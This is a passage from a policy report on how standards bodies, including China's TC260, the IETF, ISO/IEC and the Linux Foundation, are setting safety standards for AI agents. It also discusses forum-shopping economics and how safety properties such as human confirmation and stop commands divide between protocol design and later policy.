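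| Auditable records | Identity codes help to trace an agent; an audit standard is to follow | Verifiable records in important uses |
| Ability to stop | Suspension of an agent's identity | Tools to intercept and block harmful behaviour |
| Tested limits on behaviour | No part devoted to it | Testing and recalls in sensitive sectors; outside evaluation |

The policy document touches on all six properties but gives few testable details. It does not specify which purchases need the user's approval or how quickly an agent must stop. GB/Z 185 is more precise but, much like the IETF groups' work, concentrates on identity and authority. China has therefore also separated technical from governance work, although the same ministries back both and can combine them later.

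### From guidance to market access

The Standardization Administration of China's *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026), dated 27 June, ordered a mandatory standard on the basic security of agents. The Cyberspace Administration is responsible for the standard, and TC260 will manage the drafting. The notice lists three drafting organisations: China Mobile, a state-owned phone company; CESI; and the national computer emergency team. None of China's best-known consumer AI companies is on that list, though others may join the work.

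The project has 18 months, half the time ISO/IEC allow, so it would finish at the end of December 2027. It will apply to agents offered to the public and support decisions about market access, according to SESEC's *SAC Approves Key Mandatory Standards involving Intelligent and Connected Vehicles* (2026). It should therefore cover the shopping agent, which the EU's rules for high-risk systems do not. If the drafters required confirmation before an irreversible payment, the rule would bind every company selling such agents in China. The planned text is not yet public, so it is unclear whether they will.

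SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* reports that the Standardization Administration also intends to make the identity code in GB/Z 185 mandatory after testing it with pilot users. Officials plan further standards on auditing agents and on trade between agents, but have not decided whether these will be mandatory. Foreign companies therefore have reason to take GB/Z documents seriously even though they are only guidance.

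TC260 has issued guidelines for organisations that use agents. They require a security assessment before an agent goes into use and cover each stage until its suspension, according to MLex's *China issues new guidelines on deployment, use of AI agents* (2026), although they are a practice guide and not a mandatory standard. TC260 gave the public 15 days to comment on the draft, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines*, while NIST allowed 56 days for its identity paper. A short consultation helps a committee keep up with the technology, but a foreign consumer group would have had only those 15 days to translate the draft, find its weak points and reply.

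### Presence in international bodies

American companies hold all the guaranteed board seats at MCP's foundation, though Lenovo has joined Huawei there as a Gold member. Chinese companies are more visible at the IETF and the ITU. Three of the five companies whose employees presented the agentproto proposal are Chinese (Huawei, Alibaba and China Mobile).

Chinese companies have also proposed text on agents' security:

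- In August, China Telecom and ZTE's *Proposal of 1st revised baseline text for X.aaia-sec* (2026) went to the ITU's security committee. It concerns a framework and technical requirements for autonomous agents.
- At the IETF, a group led by Huawei engineers updated a draft in October (Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security Requirements for AI Agents*).
- Four China Mobile engineers proposed 55 measures for testing agents, with methods that include simulated attacks (Han, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents*).

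The benchmark by Han and colleagues addresses tested limits on behaviour, an area where most venues have done little. But both IETF texts are individual drafts that the IETF has not endorsed.

These examples show where companies are active, but they don't measure participation by country. Such a count would be hard to interpret because an engineer in California may work for Huawei. The examples also don't show that Beijing directed the proposals, although Chinese ministries do want companies to take part. A 2024 government guide to AI standards, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, set a target of contributing to at least 20 international standards by 2026. Such a target may explain why a company sends engineers to a meeting, but it doesn't explain what they propose.

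Commercial interest explains much of the agentproto proposal at least as well. Its backers include network equipment makers and a phone company, which would benefit from a standard for carrying agents' traffic. Cisco and Nokia have the same interest and supported the same text. China Mobile's motives are harder to judge because the state owns it and has asked it to help draft the mandatory standard. Its IETF benchmark draft does not show whether the company is trying to build support for that standard abroad or its engineers are simply publishing their research.

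New IP was different because China's industry ministry was one of the organisations that submitted it. A proposal from China's national body to turn AIP into an ISO/IEC standard would be comparable evidence for agents. SESEC thinks it highly likely that China will develop its protocols at home and then offer them to international bodies. World Trade Organization rules would give other countries a reason to base their regulations on the resulting standard. But China would need a two-thirds vote in the committee to start the project, and companies that had already built products around MCP could ask their national bodies to vote against it.

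## Research on forum choice and on separating technical from governance work

A sponsor that expects to lose a vote at ISO/IEC can take its protocol to another standards body. Economists have modelled this choice and tested parts of the model on bodies that write computing and telecommunications standards. Their data predate AI agents, so they show how such bodies tend to behave but don't establish what will happen to any particular agent standard.

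### A model of forum shopping

*A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) describes a game in three stages. A sponsor picks a forum, the forum examines the proposal and approves or rejects it, and potential users decide whether to adopt it. A tough forum is more likely to reject the proposal, but users trust its approval more.

Suppose a company has a new protocol for payments by agents. Nobody can tell in advance whether it is good, but everyone knows that 40 per cent of such protocols are. A good protocol is worth +10 to the shops and agent makers that adopt it, and a bad one is worth −10. The company can choose among three forums, none of which ever rejects a good protocol.

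| Forum | Chance of approval | Share of good protocols among those approved | Expected value to users | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 100% | 40% | −2 | 0% |
| Rejects half of the bad ones | 70% | 57% | +1.4 | 70% |
| Rejects all of the bad ones | 40% | 100% | +10 | 40% |

Users learn nothing from the most lenient forum's approval, so they expect 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2 and don't adopt the protocol. The middle forum approves 40 good protocols and 30 bad ones out of every 100, which raises the share of good ones to 40/70 and the expected value to +1.4, enough for users to adopt. The strictest forum would serve users much better, but it would cut the company's chance of success from 70 to 40 per cent, so the company chooses the middle forum. If it could choose from a full range of forums, it would pick one that rejected just over a third of the bad protocols.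 Its chance of success would then be nearly 80 per cent, and users would gain almost nothing.

The company can also win users over with a concession, such as licensing its patents free of charge. If this is worth 3 to users, the value of a protocol from the most lenient forum rises from −2 to +1. If the free licence reduced the company's profit by a fifth, the company would probably prefer a guaranteed 80 per cent of the profit to a 70 per cent chance of all of it.

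*The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2006) restates the model in general form. A user's benefit is *U* = *a* + *b* + *c*, where *a* is the known strength of the proposal, *b* is the hidden quality that only the forum discovers, and *c* is the value of any concessions. The forum approves the proposal if *U* + *απ* is at least zero, where *π* is the sponsor's profit and *α* is the weight the forum gives that profit. A forum with *α* = 1 would approve a protocol that left users worse off by 10 and earned its sponsor 12, while a forum with *α* = 0.5 would reject it.

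The main prediction is that sponsors of strong proposals choose friendlier forums and concede less. In the example, if 60 per cent of protocols were good, users would expect +2 from an unscreened protocol, so the company could go to the forum that passes everything. The history of MCP partly fits this prediction. Other companies had already adopted MCP when Anthropic moved it to a new foundation, so it hardly needed a tough forum's approval. Its founders also kept a veto over the text. But Anthropic may also have cared about speed, which this simple version of the model leaves out.

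A rejected sponsor can try again elsewhere, as the banks did when they took their proposal for fixed encryption keys from the IETF to ETSI. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole study sellers who start with a demanding certifier and try a less demanding one if they are rejected. This works best if the certifier keeps its rejections quiet. IETF debates are public, so anyone could learn that the banks had failed there. ETSI still took up their request, so openness may embarrass a sponsor more than it stops the sponsor from succeeding elsewhere.

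### Harm to people outside the model

The model, as Chiao and colleagues restate it, includes the interests of sponsors and users. This report extends it to people who neither sponsor the protocol nor choose it.

Suppose the payment protocol lets an agent search its user's inbox for receipts, which exposes messages from her friends. Each adoption makes the friends worse off by 3. The protocol from the middle forum is still worth +1.4 to those who adopt it, so they adopt it, and the company has no reason to look for a stricter forum. Users and friends together lose 1.6, so the overall result is a loss unless the company's profit makes up for it.

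Now suppose a safeguard would remove the harm but lower the protocol's value to adopters by 2. If the middle forum required it, that value would fall to −0.6 and nobody would adopt the protocol. The strictest forum could require the safeguard and still leave adopters with +8, but the company would avoid that forum because its chance of approval there is 40 per cent. A forum that protects outsiders therefore becomes less attractive to sponsors and gains nothing from users in return.

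The woman who buys sneakers through an agent may also be an outsider. The shop and the agent's maker adopt the protocol, and her interests affect their decision only if she can notice a weak protocol and switch to another agent. Lerner and Tirole's extension of their model to several categories of users helps only users who have a decision to make.

Lerner and Tirole find that regulation can't improve on private choices when a standard is mildly attractive, and that partial regulation makes things worse when the standard is attractive. This is a serious argument against telling companies which forum to use, but it is much weaker if a standard harms people whose losses the calculation omits. Making adopters pay for the harm would address those losses more directly than regulating the forum. If each adopter owed the friends 3 in compensation, a safeguard that cost 2 would be cheaper, and the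 company would have a reason to want it in the standard.

### The rules of 59 standards bodies

Chiao and colleagues tested the model on 59 bodies, mostly in electronics, telecommunications and information technology. They started from an existing list, followed references to others, and recorded the rules in force in October 2002. They gave each body up to four points for friendliness to sponsors:

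- it was a special interest group, often limited to holders of the relevant patents;
- all of its members were companies;
- it approved standards by simple majority;
- it was founded after 1995, the median date in the sample.

A second score, from zero to two, measured what the body required of sponsors, such as patent licences and a commitment to settle disputes before one of its own panels.

Bodies that were friendlier to sponsors demanded less of them, as the model predicts, with a correlation of −0.53 between the two scores. Bodies that required royalty-free licences averaged 0.6 points for friendliness, compared with 1.6 for the rest. The correlation was stronger in fields where a sponsor had many bodies to choose from. Bodies were also friendlier to sponsors in more mature fields, where Chiao and colleagues assumed that proposals were more attractive to users.

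The study by Chiao and colleagues offers moderate support. Its sample was not random and left out bodies that had already closed. Some groups in the sample were tiny. For example, only about five bodies (9 per cent) had a process for resolving disputes. The researchers also compared the rules of different bodies at a single point in time and did not follow any sponsor as it chose between them. They measured concessions on patents and disputes, so their results do not show whether friendly forums weaken safety requirements.

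The pattern also fits today's agent venues unevenly. The W3C decides by consensus and requires royalty-free licences, as the model predicts. The IETF would score zero for friendliness, yet it requires no patent licence. A typical Linux Foundation project is recent and decides by majority, which gives it at least two points, yet it usually requires royalty-free licences. One likely reason is that companies such as Google and Anthropic earn money from products that use a protocol, and very little from licensing it. A free licence costs them almost nothing, so it is a poor measure of how much they have conceded. Accepting a mandatory confirmation screen that loses sales would be a better measure.

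### Commercial participation and delay at the IETF

A forum's speed may influence sponsors as much as its standards of proof do. In *Standard Setting Committees*, a draft of an article published in 2012, Simcoe (2010) asked whether commercial interests slow the IETF down.

In his model, each member of a committee backs one proposal. Some delay is useful because the proposals improve with time. The delay becomes excessive if members gain privately when their own technology wins and the winner has no cheap way to compensate the losers. For example, a company whose product already uses a particular message format may hold out for it long after the committee has found one that is good enough.

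Simcoe collected 2,601 drafts that IETF working groups had received between 1993 and 2003 and revised at least once. He measured commercial interest by the share of organisations on each group's mailing list with a ".com" or ".net" address, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio. Commercial groups may also work on harder problems, so he compared standards with a control group, the documents that the IETF publishes as information or experiments. Both kinds go through the same process, but companies have much less reason to fight over a document that nobody has to follow.

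Standards took 774 days on average, and the other published documents took 595. In Simcoe's main estimate, each additional percentage point of commercial participation widened this gap by 7.8 days. Commercial participation rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies nearly eight extra months for a typical standard. The effect was largest for protocols close to the applications people use, where innovation was fastest.

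The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. When Simcoe compared documents from the same working group, the estimate fell to 5.4 days per point, while a method that allowed for authors steering contested drafts away from the standards track put it at 12.3. For standards alone, the estimate is 4.2 days, or about four months for a rise of 30 points, because part of the wider gap comes from the control documents. Email addresses are also only a rough measure of commercial stakes, and the study does not settle whether slower standards may be better ones.

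For safety proposals, Simcoe's finding about authors may be more important. In the main estimate, having an author from a university or non-profit widened the gap by a further five months. He suggests that such authors have less to trade. A company can give way on one standard in return for support on another, or offer a patent licence, whereas a consumer group that wants only one rule has nothing else to offer. This evidence is weaker because the effect was no longer statistically significant when he compared documents within the same group.

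Agent protocols have most of the features associated with long delays: they are close to the applications, they are changing quickly, and large companies have already built products around rival designs. One difference is that the IETF had few competitors in the 1990s, as Simcoe points out, so sponsors of internet standards had no real alternative. He thought the tension between speed and openness might explain the growth of consortia run by a handful of large firms. Recent examples would be MCP's foundation and the four companies that announced a shared opt-out from AI training while the IETF's own group was still arguing. If the companies competing hardest move to other venues, the IETF may reach agreement sooner, but on less important standards.

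### Who gains from international standards

The political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli studied influence in ISO, the IEC and the body that writes international accounting standards. They surveyed more than 2,000 firms in several countries and did over 200 interviews. In a 2011 summary for The Regulatory Review, *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy*, they describe private rule-making as a political process conducted in technical language.

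According to Büthe and Mattli, influence depended on whether a country's standards organisations gave firms timely information and let them present a single position, not on the country's economic power. A firm that first hears about a project at the final ballot can vote against the draft but has missed the chance to help write it. European organisations did both tasks well in product standards, where European interests tended to prevail, and American organisations did them well in finance, where American interests prevailed.

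According to AICGS (2011), a Washington research institute on German-American relations, American standards organisations had a simpler explanation. They complained that European countries increasingly voted as a bloc in ISO and the IEC, where each country has one vote. The two accounts are partly compatible, since countries that agree on a position early also tend to vote alike. But bloc voting can't explain why Americans did better in accounting standards. Büthe and Mattli's account covers both fields, though it relies heavily on what managers said about their own influence.

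If Büthe and Mattli's findings hold for agents, China would have an advantage in ISO/IEC, because its ministries coordinate the domestic committees and have already organised companies behind one protocol. This would be a change, since the University of Oxford's *Demystifying Private Sector Standards Bodies* reports that Büthe and Mattli found China and India frequently under-represented. The United States leaves more to individual companies, which may arrive at ISO/IEC with several positions. Those companies have a good reason to work at the Linux Foundation or the IETF instead, where they don't need to agree on a national position.

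### Arguments for separating technical from governance work

If companies can choose the forum, they may also prefer one whose charter excludes governance questions. But there are three good reasons for such charters.

The most familiar argument for separating technical from governance work is competence. Engineers at the IETF know how to design a message that an attacker can't forge, but they have no special knowledge of how much money a shopper should be able to lose before someone has to refund her. Specialisation has also served the internet well. Simcoe (2013) used data from the IETF and the W3C to show how the two bodies divide their work, and argued that building the internet in separate modules makes it easy to adapt to new uses. But this division is between kinds of technical work, so it supports specialisation in general more than it supports leaving out policy.

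Legitimacy is a stronger reason to separate governance from technical work. Working group members are unelected, and many work for employers with a stake in the result. The legal scholars who criticised the EU for delegating its AI rules to private committees would have even more reason to object if an engineering group, without a legislature's request, decided when an agent may spend someone's money.

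The third reason is that one mechanism can serve many policies. Suppose a payment protocol includes a standard message that proves the user's approval. A cautious bank could require the message for payments above $50, another bank could require it above $500, and a government could require it for all purchases by children. A protocol with $50 written into it would suit only the first bank, and the others would have to violate the standard or avoid it.

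Clark, Wroclawski and colleagues (2002), in *Tussle in Cyberspace*, developed this idea for the internet as a whole. They use "tussle" for the continuing struggle among users, companies and governments whose interests differ. They advise designing protocols so that the outcome can vary from place to place, because people will break a rigid design. They also recommend keeping each struggle in its own part of the system, which internet domain names fail to do. A name such as example.com both locates a machine and expresses a brand, so trademark disputes affected the system that computers use to find one another. An agent's identity code could have the same problem if it also served as a credit rating and a national ID.

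### Arguments against it

Clark and colleagues only partly support separation. They call the old rule that engineers should build "policy-free mechanism" too simplistic, because a mechanism limits which policies anyone can adopt later. They think no design is value-neutral, but that trying to separate mechanism from policy can still keep some parts of a system out of the dispute.

Agent protocols show the limit of separating technical from governance work. Suppose a protocol has no place for proof that the user approved a payment, and three years later a legislature requires such proof. Every shop and agent maker would have to change its software, and they would accurately tell the legislature how much that would cost. Similarly, a regulator could not enforce a cap on an agent's weekly spending across all shops if the protocol let nobody see the total.

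Work that one group excludes may also never be done elsewhere. AUDIT's draft charter, for example, left auditing policies to others. Such an exclusion can be reasonable, but it doesn't oblige any other body to take up the question, so a rule may go unwritten even when each group has made a sensible decision about its own scope.

A further objection is that a working standard can go unused when the companies that must adopt it have little incentive to do so. Clark and colleagues looked back at "quality of service", a set of mechanisms that would have let users ask for faster or more reliable delivery of their data. The mechanisms worked but never became an open service across the internet. Internet providers had to pay to install them, with no assurance of earning more. Providers also felt little competitive pressure, because users could mark their traffic as urgent but could not steer it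 to a provider that honoured the mark. Do Not Track, a finished signal that few websites had reason to obey, failed in much the same way. A stop command that passes from one agent to the next could fail too, because every company in the chain would have to pay to support it, while most of the benefit would go to a user who can't see which companies do.

Separating technical from governance work is easiest to defend when the technical mechanism allows strict policies and someone has a reason to adopt them. A working group can check the first condition itself. The second usually depends on buyers, insurers or legislators outside the group, so the group has reason to consult them while the format can still change.

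### The IETF's guidance on users and human rights

The IETF has published documents that support much of the case against strictly separating technical from governance work. In *The Internet is for End Users* (RFC 8890; Nottingham, 2020), the Internet Architecture Board accepts that participants who believe they are making "only technical decisions" are partly defining what is possible on the internet. The board believes that IETF decisions should favour end users when their interests conflict with those of others.

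In the forum-shopping model's terms, the IETF would give sponsors less weight if it followed this advice. That should make its approval more credible, but also give a company with a strong product another reason to go elsewhere. In *Certifying New Technologies*, Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2005) found that a standards body certifies effectively only if it gives enough weight to users' interests, but that closeness to users may deter sponsors.

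The advice to favour "end users" is harder to apply to agents than to browsers, because a single action can affect several people whose interests differ. A woman buying sneakers wants her agent to keep her identity private, while the owner of a small shop wants to know who is responsible for an order of 400 pairs. Both are people the internet serves, so the advice does not decide between them.

RFC 8890 is also only informational, and RIPE Labs' *the internet is for empowerment of end users* reports that not everyone in the IETF agrees with it. An earlier decision had more practical effect. As APNIC's *RFC 8890* (2020) recounts, the IETF reached consensus that widespread covert monitoring is bad for the internet and that IETF protocols should be designed to reduce the risk. APNIC calls this a technical argument with political motives and consequences. Supporters of safety rules could use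 the same approach, and would probably get further at the IETF by describing an unapproved payment as an attack that the protocol should resist than by asking the group to protect consumers.

*Research into Human Rights Protocol Considerations* (RFC 8280; ten Oever and Cath, 2017) proposes guidelines that help engineers consider human rights as they write a protocol, much as earlier guidelines did for privacy. Its "outcome transparency" heading covers whether people can understand a protocol's effects, including unintended ones. A team designing agent payments could use this heading to ask what happens to a shopper who approves a purchase without understanding the limits she has set.

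*Guidelines for Human Rights Protocol and Architecture Considerations* (Grover and ten Oever, 2024) updated this work. Both documents come from the IETF's sister organisation for research and are informational, so a working group may ignore them. A group can use their questions to find a problem early, when it is easier to fix, but the questions don't give an outsider anything to test.

### Dividing the six safety properties

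The arguments on both sides suggest a more useful division than "technical" and "governance": features that must be in the protocol from the start because later rules will depend on them, and choices that can wait and can differ between countries and companies. The table applies this division to the six safety properties.

| Property | What the standard has to provide | What others can decide later |
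|---|---|---|
| Identity | A way to trace an agent to someone who answers for it | Who may trace it, and on what grounds |
| Limited and revocable authority | Limits, an expiry time and a way to withdraw permission early | How high the limits are |
| Human confirmation | Proof of what the user saw and approved | Which actions need approval |
| Auditable records | Linked entries that reveal tampering | How long to keep them, and who may read them |
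| Ability to stop | A stop message that reaches every agent the first one has started | Who may send it, and how quickly agents must obey |
| Tested limits on behaviour | A repeatable test and a common way to report results | The score an agent needs to pass |

The middle column still contains many choices about values. Traceability, for instance, makes both refunds and surveillance easier, so either including it in a standard or leaving it out favors some values over others.

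Clark and colleagues faced a similar choice over identity on the internet. They opposed a single global register of users and preferred a framework in which people could identify themselves in different ways to different parties. As a possible compromise, they suggested letting people remain anonymous but making it hard to hide their anonymity, much as a caller can withhold a phone number and the recipient can refuse to answer. An agent could likewise decline to name its user while disclosing that it is an agent, and a shop could decide whether to sell to it. The protocol would have to require a signal that identifies agents, and agents that present themselves as ordinary browsers do not send one today.
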